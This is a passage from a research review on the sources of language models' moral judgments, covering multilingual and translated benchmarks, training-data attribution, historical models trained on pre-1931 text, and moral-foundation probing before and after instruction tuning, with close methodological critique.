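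The averages also go out of date. The 2025 studies still used Pew's figures from 2013. Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) reports that between 2013 and 2025, the share of people who consider divorce morally wrong rose from 53% to 65% in India and fell from 61% to 55% in Nigeria. A model that had learned current Indian opinion perfectly would lose points when scored against the 2013 figures.

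## Multilingual models compared across languages

Most of the country studies named a country in an English prompt. Researchers can instead ask the question in the country's own language, using a model trained on text in many languages. The model's verdicts should be the same in every language if it has one set of norms, and should follow the views of the people who write each language if it has several. Its verdicts could also vary for reasons unrelated to anyone's views, such as too little Czech in its training text. Language is also only a rough substitute for culture, since people in dozens of countries write in English or Arabic.

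### The moral direction in five languages

Hämmerl and colleagues computed the moral direction in Arabic, Czech, German, English and Mandarin Chinese. They compared the multilingual model XLM-R with five monolingual models. They machine-translated the verbs and question templates, and gave all the models extra training on translations of the same English sentence pairs. The table shows how the scores correlate with the answers of Schramowski and colleagues' online participants, and with the scores for the same questions in English.

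| Language | XLM-R and people | Single-language model and people | XLM-R and its English scores | Single-language model and the English model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.86 | 0.86 | – | – |
| Arabic | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Czech | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Chinese | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The scores match the human answers well in all five languages, but those answers all come from one international group. Nobody collected answers specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers, so the 0.77 for Arabic doesn't show that the model reflects their views. The questions were also not designed to bring out cultural differences.

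German and Chinese scores are closer to the English ones in XLM-R than in the single-language models. Hämmerl and colleagues see this as possible interference from English, but the differences are small, and the shared sentence pairs could also have made all the models more alike. In another version of XLM-R, trained to give translated sentences similar embeddings, scores in different languages agreed with one another more closely than any model's scores agreed with people's. Additional training can evidently remove differences between languages.

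The researchers examined the remaining differences by scoring film subtitles and reading the translated sentence pairs whose scores differed most. The largest gaps were mostly scoring errors. XLM-R gave the German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") a score of 0.65, probably because the German word for poison looks like the English "gift". "I'll strangle you!" scored −0.62 in English and 0.90 in German. In Czech, sentences containing the word for "generous" scored negatively, while those containing "crowbar" or "murderer" scored positively. The Czech-only model avoided most of these errors. It was trained on 80 GB of Czech text, compared with 4.4 GB for XLM-R.

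The models' scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire also did not match the average pattern of answers from people in the Czech Republic, Germany, the United States or China. This is weak evidence about norms, because the researchers had to reword many items to stop single words from determining the scores. The human samples were mostly educated and left-leaning, and in the three Western countries, individuals or political groups differed more than the countries did.

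### Survey answers before and after further training

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, studied whether training a model in one language changes the values it expresses in another. They tested mT5, a multilingual model that fills gaps in text, on 237 statements in 13 languages, which Arora and colleagues had derived from World Values Survey questions. One was "It is … to do interesting work", with "important" and "unimportant" as the options. Whichever option mT5 gave the higher probability counted as its answer. Many of the statements concern happiness, trust or politics, so the test covers much more than morality.

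The researchers then continued the gap-filling training on 2,000 or 10,000 sentences in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, taken from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran. These collections contain translations of the same sentences, so the researchers could change the language while keeping the content the same. They also tried training on English articles from the *New Yorker*, Reuters and Fox News.

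Training on 2,000 sentences of Wikipedia or news text changed 7 to 35% of the answers, and training on the same amount of scripture changed 9 to 43%. Which answers changed depended mainly on the language of the questions. Within each of the 13 question languages, much the same answers tended to change whatever language the training text was in, and on average only 14% of the changes occurred with just one training language.

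Among the news sources, Reuters tended to change the most answers, although the researchers had chosen it as politically neutral. We would not expect this if the model were mainly absorbing values from the new text. A simpler explanation is that many of the original answers were close to a coin toss, so almost any further training could flip them. Choenni and colleagues likewise suspect that the model is less confident in some languages than in others.

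They also estimated which training sentences had contributed most to each change. When training in different languages caused the same change, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of one another, so the sentences' meaning was probably not the main cause. Training on the same sentences with their words shuffled would be a useful control.

The answers matched the survey poorly before and after the extra training. Answers in Tagalog moved closer to the survey results for Germany, Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam, with correlations rising by 0.11 to 0.26. Tagalog is a language of the Philippines, so these gains probably mean the model had become better at giving sensible answers in general. German answers moved closer to German opinion, but Urdu answers moved away from Pakistani opinion, and Vietnamese answers moved away from Vietnamese opinion.

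Training on all four languages together made the pattern of similarities between languages more like the pattern between real countries than training on any one language did. This gives some support to the idea of separate norms.

### Moral benchmarks in translation

In the first version of *One Model, Many Morals* (September 2025), University of Michigan researchers translated two English benchmarks, ETHICS and MoralExceptQA, into Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu. MoralExceptQA is a set of 148 scenarios about breaking a rule. In a later revision, they replaced German and Urdu with Arabic and Russian, and tested 13 open-weight models. They also added a Chinese benchmark and UniMoral, for which people had judged dilemmas separately in each language. The models generally did best in English, and Arabic and Hindi were among the hardest languages.

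Some of the gaps between languages are too large to be moral disagreements. On the part of ETHICS about duties and excuses, one Gemma 4 model scored 0.94 in English, 0.13 in Hindi and 0.11 in Arabic, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest Qwen3.5 model also scored 0.13 in Hindi on this part, but it scored 0.93 in Hindi on questions about justice. Guessing would give about 0.5 if the two answers were equally common, so a score near 0.1 means the model usually gave the opposite of the expected answer. It is hard to imagine a community that disagrees with English speakers about nearly every excuse. It is much more likely that the models misinterpreted the translated instructions or the meaning of "1" and "0".

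### Matching answers to training documents

The Michigan researchers also looked for the sources of one model's answers. They chose OLMo-2-32B because Ai2 has published its training data, and followed the method that Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, developed for finding passages a model's output shares with its training text:

1. Find the longest word sequences in the answer that also occur, word for word, in the training data. A sequence can't run past the end of a sentence.
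2. Multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each sequence, and keep the sequences with the lowest products. The limit is one for every 20 tokens of the answer, so an answer of 450 tokens can have up to 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each sequence, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

The second step favours long and unusual sequences. For example, if "duty", "to" and "disclose" make up 0.003%, 2.5% and 0.001% of all tokens, the product of their frequencies is 7.5 × 10⁻¹². "One of the" would have a far higher product because all three words are common.

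The first version of the study traced 75 English answers. The revision traced 26,382 English answers, 6,072 Chinese answers to the Chinese benchmark, and 970 answers in UniMoral's five non-English languages.

Pretraining supplied 97% of the documents that Liu and colleagues indexed, midtraining under 3% and post-training 0.05%. Documents picked at random would therefore come almost entirely from pretraining, so even if nearly all the matches did too, this wouldn't show that the model learned its moral reasoning before post-training. If 1% of the matches came from post-training, that would be nearly 20 times its share of the documents.

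The researchers conclude that the model rarely copies, because the density of matched sequences was low in every language, from 0.018 in Hindi to 0.039 in Russian. But their search capped this density at 0.05, so it could not have found much more. They also report that only about 1% of the copied tokens were in the part of the answer that gives the decision, which is unsurprising because the decision is a single digit. More informatively, correct and incorrect answers had the same density, about 0.031, which suggests that copying does not explain the model's successes.

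For each language, the revision lists the ten web pages with the most matches. If the model had learned local norms from local writers, we might expect these pages to be in the language of the answers.

| Language of the answers | Pages in that language | Pages in English | Mixed or other | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0 | 8 | 2 | A blog about Lebanese politics |
| Chinese | 9 | 0 | 1 | A site about the video-game industry |
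| Hindi | 1 | 9 | 0 | An Indian court judgment |
| Russian | 4 | 6 | 0 | A guide to studying for exams |
| Spanish | 1 | 6 | 3 | A dictionary entry for "whip" |

Seven of the ten pages for Arabic are about the Middle East, although five of those come from a single blog, and nine of the pages for Hindi are about India or South Asia. But the pages for both languages are mostly in English, and an English page can match an Arabic answer only if it quotes some Arabic or the answer includes some English. The pages for Chinese are in Chinese, but several are about restaurants, video games or modern architecture. The counts are also small, with only nine matches for each of the most frequent Russian pages.

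None of this shows where the model learned a norm. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matched document as a cause of the output. The method finds shared wording, but a model could learn that betrayal is wrong from thousands of stories that share no unusual phrase with its answer. A match can also be unrelated to the verdict. For English answers, the most frequent sources include a textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management and a debate about utilitarianism, each with over 10,000 matches. Some of the prompts asked the model to apply theories such as utilitarianism, so its answers would share phrases with these pages whichever verdict it gave.

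Retraining the model without certain documents would test whether those documents have a causal effect, but it would be extremely expensive at this size. Liu and colleagues note that the usual ways of estimating the effect are also impractical for trillions of tokens.

### Translation errors, weak language skills or different norms

Translation is the easiest explanation to investigate. The Michigan researchers found that translations of the same scenario had similar multilingual sentence embeddings. But they plotted only ten scenarios per group, and this check could easily miss a lost "not" or a word that makes an act sound slightly worse. UniMoral gives better evidence because its human judgments were not translated from another language. The models' verdicts in English, Spanish and Russian differed on 9 to 13% of its items, so some disagreement remains without translation. On the translated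 English benchmarks, English and Spanish verdicts differed on 18% of items, and English and Russian verdicts on 20%. Translation may explain part of the higher disagreement on those benchmarks, but they also contain different questions from UniMoral.

People seem to understand machine-translated stories well. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into the other 13 languages and asked readers to write the moral of the story. Morals from two readers of a translation were about as similar as morals from two readers of the original. But a question can be translated accurately and still not suit the people who are asked it. *MET* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for translating culture-specific items without adapting them. A question about tipping a waiter, for example, means little to people in a country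 where nobody tips.

Weak language skills are the best-supported explanation for the differences between languages. They explain why XLM-R made Czech errors that the Czech-only model avoided, and probably also the lowest Hindi and Arabic scores. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models improved especially in those two languages, as we would expect if the smaller ones understood them poorly, but the Gemma 4 models did not follow this pattern. Most of the benchmarks use labels from English speakers, so the larger Qwen models could also have scored higher in Hindi by applying English speakers' norms more consistently.

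If the answers reflected real differences between communities, a model's answers in Urdu should match the opinions of Urdu speakers better than those of other people. Choenni and colleagues found little evidence of this, since the correlations were low, but mT5 is a small model and the forced choices were unstable. Hämmerl and colleagues found that some differences between the single-language models also appeared in XLM-R. These shared differences are less likely to be accidents of one model's training, but they could still come from the translated questions, which were the same for both kinds of model.

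The evidence therefore suggests that a large core of moral judgments is shared across languages, and that many of the differences are due to error. The evidence is much weaker on contested matters such as divorce, where a model could have learned local norms that these tests fail to detect.

### Whether multilingual assistants flatten moral differences

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a post-trained assistant, 13 questions on contested matters from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, in the languages in which people had taken the surveys. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the answers by how many people had used each language.

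The answers varied between languages, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Moral differences between Western countries and the rest of the world tended to be smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys, while differences within each group were similar or slightly larger.

The effect depended on the subject. The model's answers on tax cheating and bribery were almost equally harsh in every language, and harsher than people's. On abortion, divorce and homosexuality, its answers clustered around the range found in Western countries. For non-Western countries, the paper inconsistently describes the model as stricter than the local population but also as drawn towards the more permissive Western range. On political violence, the model's answers differed more between countries than people's did, so "flattening" does not describe its answers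 on every subject.

Part of the flattening comes from the study's design. The prompts did not name a country, so every country that uses only Spanish in the surveys received the same scores. English has a weight of 98% in the United States and 86% in Kenya, so the model's scores for the two countries are nearly identical whatever it has learned about Kenya, and the same problem affects Spain and Mexico. Prompts that named the country as well as using its language would show whether the scores are similar because the model knows too little about the countries or because the prompts did not identify them.

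Wu and Piper did specify the country. They told models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer as a native speaker from that country. The models' story morals resembled the human ones, and human evaluators preferred the models' morals. But the models' morals varied less across languages than the human ones and expressed a narrower set of values.

We should be cautious about interpreting this as a loss of cultural diversity, because most of the variety in the human morals was between individual readers. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, morals from readers of different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised it by only 0.011, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A model that gives everyone a similar, sensible moral would lose this variety even if it represented every culture's norms equally well. Both 2026 studies tested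 assistants, so the narrowing could also have come from post-training. Running the same tests on a multilingual base model and its post-trained version would show whether the narrowing appears before or during post-training.

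## Models trained only on old text

A multilingual model learns from all its languages at once, so it is hard to trace a norm to one community's text. Text from different periods is easier to separate, because researchers can train a model only on text written before a chosen date. If norms come from the pretraining corpus, a model whose corpus ends in 1930 should rate some acts as wrong that a current model rates as acceptable, and vice versa.

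Asking a current model about the past is a poor substitute for using a model trained only on old text. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compared the predictions of six language models with survey answers from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. The models could often predict a country's attitudes at one point in time, but they were unreliable at predicting how those attitudes changed. One model made similar predictions about Canadian views on abortion for 1999 and 2022, although the real views had shifted markedly.

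### Old books and news in a modern encoder

In the longer version of *The Moral Choice Machine*, published in 2020, Schramowski and colleagues adapted the Universal Sentence Encoder to old text. Its developers had trained it on modern web text, and Schramowski's team trained it further on each of seven collections: books from three periods, news from three periods, and a mixture of religious books and the constitutions of 193 countries. They then ranked 125 acts by whether questions about them lay closer to "yes" or to "no". The table shows some of the ranks, with 1 for the most approved act.

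| Act | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–1799 | Books 1800–1899 | News 1987 | News 1996–97 | News 2008–09 | Religion and constitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become a good parent | 26 | 75 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 31 |
| Go to church | 110 | 73 | 57 | 94 | 19 | 27 | 11 |
| Be moral | 19 | 32 | 113 | 27 | 68 | 53 | 121 |
| Trust a machine | 97 | 121 | 13 | 73 | 86 | 56 | 118 |
| Divorce my wife | 47 | 28 | 123 | 123 | 115 | 125 | 96 |
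| Steal money | 103 | 104 | 112 | 102 | 122 | 101 | 110 |
| Kill people | 75 | 98 | 122 | 107 | 123 | 84 | 67 |

Stealing money ranks low in every collection. Some of the differences between the collections are plausible. Going to church ranks highest in the religious and constitutional texts, while going to work and going to school rank second and third in the news of 2008–09. Schramowski and colleagues also report that eating meat lost approval in the news between 1987 and 2008–09.

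Other rankings are hard to believe. In books from the 1700s, divorcing one's wife ranks well above becoming a good parent. In the religious and constitutional texts, killing people ranks far above being moral. In the oldest books, torturing a friend ranks third and drinking water ranks in the bottom five.

Part of each ranking probably comes from the encoder's earlier training on modern text. Divorce never appears in the 1987 news, yet divorcing one's wife still ranks 123rd for that collection. The encoders also learned from very different amounts of old text, from about 107,000 sentences (the 1987 news) to 231 million (the 19th-century books). Retraining the encoder separately on two halves of the 19th-century books would show how much the ranks vary by chance. Without such a check, the differences between periods are weak evidence of moral change.

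### Bestsellers by decade

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, used larger models and more recent text. They collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019 and fine-tuned three post-trained models on each decade's novels. They then gave the models unfinished sentences, such as one about the CEO interviewing the narrator, and had GPT-4 classify the people in the replies.

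With Llama 3 70B, the share of replies in which the CEO was a woman rose from 8% for the 1950s to 22% for the 2010s. The share in which a woman's fiancé was also a woman rose from 2% to 12%, and the share blaming a Muslim for defacing a monument rose from 22% to 48%. These figures reflect stereotypes and visibility more than norms, since a novel with few female bosses doesn't necessarily imply that women shouldn't be bosses.

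Each percentage comes from only 50 replies, so the changes between neighbouring decades are unreliable. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the attacks of September 11, 2001 explain the rise in replies blaming a Muslim from 26% for the 1990s to 38% for the 2000s. That is a rise from 13 replies to 19, and the model fine-tuned on novels from the 1980s gave 18 such replies.

They also conclude that the biases come mainly from the novels, because the three models gave similar answers after fine-tuning. But all three had already been trained on large amounts of modern text, which could equally explain why they all portrayed most nurses as women. The models may also have been trained on the novels already. Books3, a widely used training collection, contains 59% of the novels from the 1950s and 92% of those from the 2000s.

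Fine-tuning can make a model imitate the prose of a period without removing what it learned from later text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that fine-tuned models wrote period prose well enough to fool an automated judge, but that people could still tell it from authentic text. In principle, only training a model from scratch on old text keeps out the influence of later writing.

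### Historical language models

A historical language model is trained from scratch only on text written before a chosen date. The table lists the main examples from 2025 and 2026, along with a modern model built for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Size of corpus | Latest text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | English, almost all books | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
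| Ranke-4B (a family) | 4 billion | Historical text | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the model |
| Wieszcz-XIX (three sizes) | 47, 107 and 349 million | Polish, mostly periodicals | 6.7 billion tokens | 1918 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 13 billion | Web pages | Same training budget as Talkie-1930 | Present day |

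In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call models trained only on old text "vintage" language models, a phrase they credit to Owain Evans. Their training cut-off has a practical advantage because, as Willison (2026) points out, American copyright has expired on everything published before 1931.

The developers of these models test whether the cut-off holds by measuring how surprising the model finds later words and events. A common measure is

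bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes in the text

where P(text) is the probability that the model gives to the text. A ten-letter word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits, or 1 bit per byte, and a less expected word costs more. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, reports that the largest Polish model needed 0.89 bits per byte for terms from its own period and 3.95 for terms from after 1918. Bielik, a modern Polish model, needed 1.39 and 1.26. When Kocur prompted the historical model to continue a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the year as 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

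Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *A Language Model from 1913*. TypewriterLM and other historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cut-offs, while Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities changed little across the same years. The historical models therefore mostly lack modern knowledge, as they must if researchers are to use them to study norms.

### Twelve contested acts

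The most direct measurement of a historical model's moral outlook comes from an experiment on people. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to Talkie changes how people today see the morality of the past in *Time Machine Experiments*. They needed moral questions on which both Talkie and a current model, GPT-5.5, could take a position.

They adapted twelve questions from old opinion polls into unfinished sentences without moral vocabulary. A 1936 question about whether respondents approved of a married woman earning money became the opening of a sentence about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for both. The other eleven concern:

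- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- sex before marriage, same-sex relations and marriage between people of different races
- the death penalty, spanking a child and police permits for buying guns
- women in high political office and openly homosexual teachers

The researchers asked each model for a one-word judgment and then a reason. They did this 25 times per item and chose one completion to represent the model, usually one that gave the more common judgment. The two models gave opposite judgments on ten of the twelve items.

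The paper does not list every verdict, but it prints three of Talkie's. In Talkie's answers, the death penalty for murder was "justifiable" because no punishment could be too severe for such a crime, spanking a misbehaving child was "justifiable" because it prevents worse behaviour, and marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful" because racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage". Yakura and colleagues note that the sampled answers on spanking and euthanasia fell on both sides, so the verdict on spanking is less settled than it looks.

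We would expect these verdicts if models absorb the norms of their training text, but we can't use ten out of twelve to estimate how much morality has changed since 1930, because the researchers deliberately chose contested subjects. They found four of the items by looking for survey questions on which opinion had moved most. They did not include theft, murder or betrayal, on which the two models would probably agree.

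GPT-5.5 is also a poor comparison for isolating the effect of the corpus. It is a finished assistant, so its moral judgments could come from OpenAI's post-training instead of modern web text. It avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 initial answers, and the researchers then limited it to two possible verdicts, a restriction they did not place on Talkie.

Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie's verdicts on the eight items taken from Gallup surveys with the majority answer in the oldest available poll for each. The two matched on five items. Flipping a coin for each item would do at least that well more than a third of the time. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so some of the mismatches could reflect changes in opinion after Talkie's cut-off. Either way, the comparison gives little support to the idea that Talkie's verdicts reflect the public opinion of its time.

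The effect on the 240 participants was clearer. Before the conversation, they rated people of a century ago as valuing kindness and honesty more than people do today. This gap disappeared among those who talked to Talkie, going from 0.80 points in favour of the past to 0.07 in favour of the present on a seven-point scale. It hardly changed among those who talked to GPT-5.5. This is evidence of how people respond to Talkie, not of how accurately it represents 1930.

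### Prejudice in Wieszcz-XIX

Kocur examined prejudice in Wieszcz-XIX's output, both when a prompt invites it and when it does not. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the 107-million-parameter model produced an antisemitic stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest model imitated demographic analysis and invented contradictory population figures. Because the prompt named a hostile debate, these two samples show that the models can reproduce that debate, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

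To estimate that, Kocur gave the largest model 2,577 openings from texts that did not mention any national, ethnic or religious group. An automatic word search found such a group in 320 of the continuations, or 12.4%. Kocur then read 32 of the 320 in random order and judged three to be prejudiced. If that proportion held for the rest, about 1.2% of all continuations would be prejudiced. Because this estimate rests on only three cases, the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

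Five current language models judged an earlier set of 301 continuations by the same written criterion, but the highest rate of prejudice they found was more than six times the lowest. The hand count covers only one model. Running the same openings through a modern Polish base model would show how much of the prejudice is specific to the old corpus.

### From the model to its era

A historical model's moral judgments are evidence about the text it was trained on. To treat them as evidence about an era, we also need to know that the text comes from that era, that it represents the people who lived then, and that later training has not changed the judgments.

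Later text that leaks into the corpus is the smaller problem. Old scans contain library stamps and later notes, and catalogues assign some books to the wrong year. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie, which has a 1930 cut-off, correctly named the person who was American president in 1936. For Wieszcz-XIX, Kocur removed 3,733 of about 298,000 documents, including 331 that mentioned Hitler, but known later text still makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. Leaked text would tend to make a model's norms more modern, so it can't easily explain why Talkie objects to interracial marriage, but it could hide other differences between the model's norms and those of the present.

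A cut-off also sets only the latest date of the training text, so a "model from 1913" is closer to a model of the preceding hundred years. TypewriterLM's corpus, for example, starts in 1700 and dates mostly from the 19th century. It contains both defences of slavery and abolitionist arguments, so the model's default answer could reflect a mixture of views that no generation held.

The bias in what libraries kept is more serious. One collection of digitised books from Harvard Library supplies 97.68% of TypewriterLM's corpus. Records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, are one of the few sources of ordinary speech, and they make up 0.07%. The Jagiellonian Library in Kraków digitised 78.6% of Wieszcz-XIX's text. These models are therefore much better evidence of the norms of people who published, and whose work librarians preserved, than of the norms of servants or farm labourers,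 most of whom left no books.

This also complicates comparisons between historical models. If TypewriterLM and Wieszcz-XIX disagreed about a moral question, the cause could be the difference between England and Poland or between books and newspapers. Comparisons within the Ranke-4B family are more promising, because its models have different cut-offs but the same number of parameters. Asking all of them about the treatment of civilians in war, for example, might show whether text from the First World War changed the answer.

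Post-training can introduce modern preferences into a model trained only on old text. According to the model card for talkie, its developers made the chat version by fine-tuning the base model on questions and answers drawn from old reference works, including etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides. They then applied DPO, a form of preference training, with a language model as the judge. The etiquette manuals could make the chat version more proper than the base model, and a modern judge could make it more like a modern assistant.

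Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern judgment out of TypewriterLM. Apart from a short list of function words, every word in an answer had to occur in a passage from before 1914. Modern models still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples and helped choose which answers to keep, so the method reduced modern judgment but did not eliminate it.

It is unclear which version of Talkie produced the verdicts in the experiment on moral decline. Yakura and colleagues describe the deployed system as instruction-tuned in one appendix but say in another that the historical model has no instruction tuning. This matters because only the base model's verdicts would be free of a modern judge's influence.

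### Chronologic and the modern twin

Even experts find it difficult to tell whether a model represents a period well. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model on text from 1800 to 1875 and asked two humanities scholars to distinguish its output from genuine writing from the period. Each scholar mistook about 40% of the genuine excerpts for machine output.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, built a test that relies on period texts instead. Its 866 questions are based on 187 English-language sources from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as a history of Indian education written by a nationalist in 1922, and the correct answer comes from a text of that kind. The wrong answers include modern imitations and passages written from another point of view.

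The researchers measured whether a model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. They also had models write their own answers, which another model judged. The scores from the two methods are not comparable.

| Model | Method | Filling gaps | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | Probabilities | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
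| Talkie-1930, chat | Probabilities | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| Talkie's modern twin, base | Probabilities | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Talkie-1930, chat | Own answers | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Own answers | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie's base model had the best probabilities of the models tested in this way and clearly outperformed its modern twin. Some of that lead comes from style, since a modern model assigns low probability to old-fashioned wording whatever it means. Some could also come from memorisation. Underwood and colleagues checked four models for signs that they had memorised the sources, but they did not check Talkie, whose 260 billion tokens of old text could easily include the same books. The chat version's much lower score for knowledge is another reason to test the base model.

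GPT-6 Astra is far better at writing its own answers, but Underwood and colleagues found that recent commercial models exaggerate the ways old prose departs from today's norms, for example by making female characters too pious. A current model asked for a Victorian moral opinion may therefore make the past look more different than it was.

*Chronologic* tests how well a model fits a period, and morality is only a small part of that. Underwood and colleagues propose a moral application, measuring how the probability a model assigns to advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the date, country or genre given in the prompt. They don't think any current model is accurate enough to provide a firm basis for this.

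Talkie-1930's modern twin has the same architecture and training budget, so it would be a much better comparison than GPT-5.5 for testing where norms come from. Yakura and colleagues recommend the twin for future work but did not use it, and Underwood and colleagues scored it only on period fit. No published study appears to have compared the moral judgments of Talkie-1930 and its twin.

Such a study could give both base models the twelve unfinished sentences, plus others about acts that nearly everyone condemns, and compare the probabilities of approving and disapproving words. If the twin's completions matched GPT-5.5's on interracial marriage and Talkie's on theft, model size and post-training could no longer explain the difference. Web pages and old books would still differ in genre as well as date, so a third model, trained on modern books and newspapers, would help to separate the two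 effects.

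## Moral foundations in fourteen models before and after instruction tuning

Researchers can isolate the effect of post-training by comparing a base model with the assistant its developers made from it. Yu and colleagues did this for seven pairs of open models: Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion), Qwen3-30B and Mistral-7B. They looked for the five moral foundations in the hidden states of all fourteen models and concluded that moral structure emerges in pretraining, and that post-training "selectively rewires" it without creating it.

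### Building a direction for each foundation

The directions come from short vignettes, most of which describe someone breaking a norm. In one care vignette, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway. A control category covers breaches of mere social convention. Yu and colleagues started with a set published by psychologists and had GPT-5 mini write more in the same style, for a total of 216 to 242 per category. Experts checked the new ones, and 39 participants rated the behavior in the original and generated moral vignettes about equally wrong (3.45 and 3.31 on a five-point scale).

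The researchers recorded each model's hidden state at the last token of every vignette. At each layer, the direction for a foundation is

v = (average of h over A − average of h over B) / ‖average of h over A − average of h over B‖

Here h is a hidden state, A is the set of vignettes for that foundation, B is the set about social conventions, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. To compare two foundations, the researchers put the second foundation's vignettes in B.

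Because the vignettes share a format, the subtraction removes much of what comes from style, but not differences in severity. Mocking an amputee is worse than most breaches of convention, so all five directions could partly reflect how serious an offence is. Automatic sentiment scores showed no consistent difference in tone between the moral and conventional vignettes, but they measure how positive the wording is, which can be neutral even when the act described is terrible.

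To test the directions on ordinary writing, Yu and colleagues turned to the Reddit comments that Trager and colleagues had labelled by foundation. They kept comments with a single, confident label, gave the models only the text, and projected each hidden state onto the directions. They then measured how far apart the scores of the labelled and control comments were:

W̃ = W₁ / pooled standard deviation

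The Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match those in the other. If four comments about authority score 2, 3, 4 and 5 and four control comments score 1, 2, 3 and 4, every score has to move by 1, so W₁ is 1. Dividing this by the standard deviation within each group, 1.29, gives a standardized distance of 0.77.

### Modest separation in all seven base models

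Yu and colleagues found a separation in all 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations, with standardized distances from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate (median 0.39) and loyalty the hardest (0.24). Qwen2.5-7B had the highest average, 0.59, so the larger models had no advantage here.

These distances are small. In the median base model, a labelled comment outscored a control comment about 61% of the time for authority and about 56% for loyalty, where guessing would give 50%. For each combination, the researchers also reported only the largest distance among the many layers where the labelled comments scored higher on average. A direction unrelated to the foundation would usually show some separation at its best layer too. Choosing the layer on half of the comments and measuring the distance on the other half would show how much of the distance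 remains.

It is also unclear what the control comments are. Yu and colleagues call them a "Social Norm" baseline but in one passage describe them as non-moral posts, and Trager and colleagues' annotators had no label for social norms. If the controls are non-moral posts, the Reddit test shows that the directions separate moral comments from non-moral ones, which is easier than separating moral comments from comments about social norms.

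Yu and colleagues give the size of the corpus as 61,200 posts, but it contains 16,123 comments. Trager and colleagues' figures for how many people annotated each comment imply about 61,100 annotations, so Yu and colleagues may have counted every annotation as a separate post. If so, the same comment could appear several times, which would make the results look more statistically certain than they are.

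### Changes after instruction tuning

To measure the effect of post-training, the researchers took the layer that worked best in each base model and computed the distance at the same layer of the tuned version.

| Model | Change in standardized distance after tuning |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Care up by 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No foundation changed by more than 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | Sanctity up by 0.25 |
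| Qwen2.5-7B | All five down, by 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Larger Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3-30B | Smaller changes, mostly down |

This design is biased towards finding a decline, because it measures the base model at its peak and the tuned model at a layer that may not be its own peak. The increases for Llama and Mistral are therefore more convincing than the decreases for Qwen. Even at their own peaks, though, the tuned Qwen2.5 models usually scored no higher than the base models did at theirs. Small changes are also uncertain, since 5 of the 35 changes had the opposite sign when measured by AUC.

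Yu and colleagues also counted reversals, which are layers where comments labelled with a foundation scored lower than the control comments on that foundation's direction. After tuning, reversals fell from 33% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 25% to 3% in Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen2.5-7B had none before or after tuning, while the larger Qwen2.5 models had many in their middle layers.

A direction with no relation to the labels would be reversed about half the time, so a 33% reversal rate is poor for a base model that supposedly represents all five foundations. The result may reflect the method more than the model. The directions come from single-sentence vignettes and the test uses Reddit comments, so a reversal shows that a direction failed to carry over from one kind of text to the other. A base model's hidden state at the last token mainly serves to predict the next word, so it could differ a lot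 between a vignette and the end of a forum comment. Instruction tuning might make the two kinds of text more comparable without changing how the model represents morality.

### Steering answers to a questionnaire

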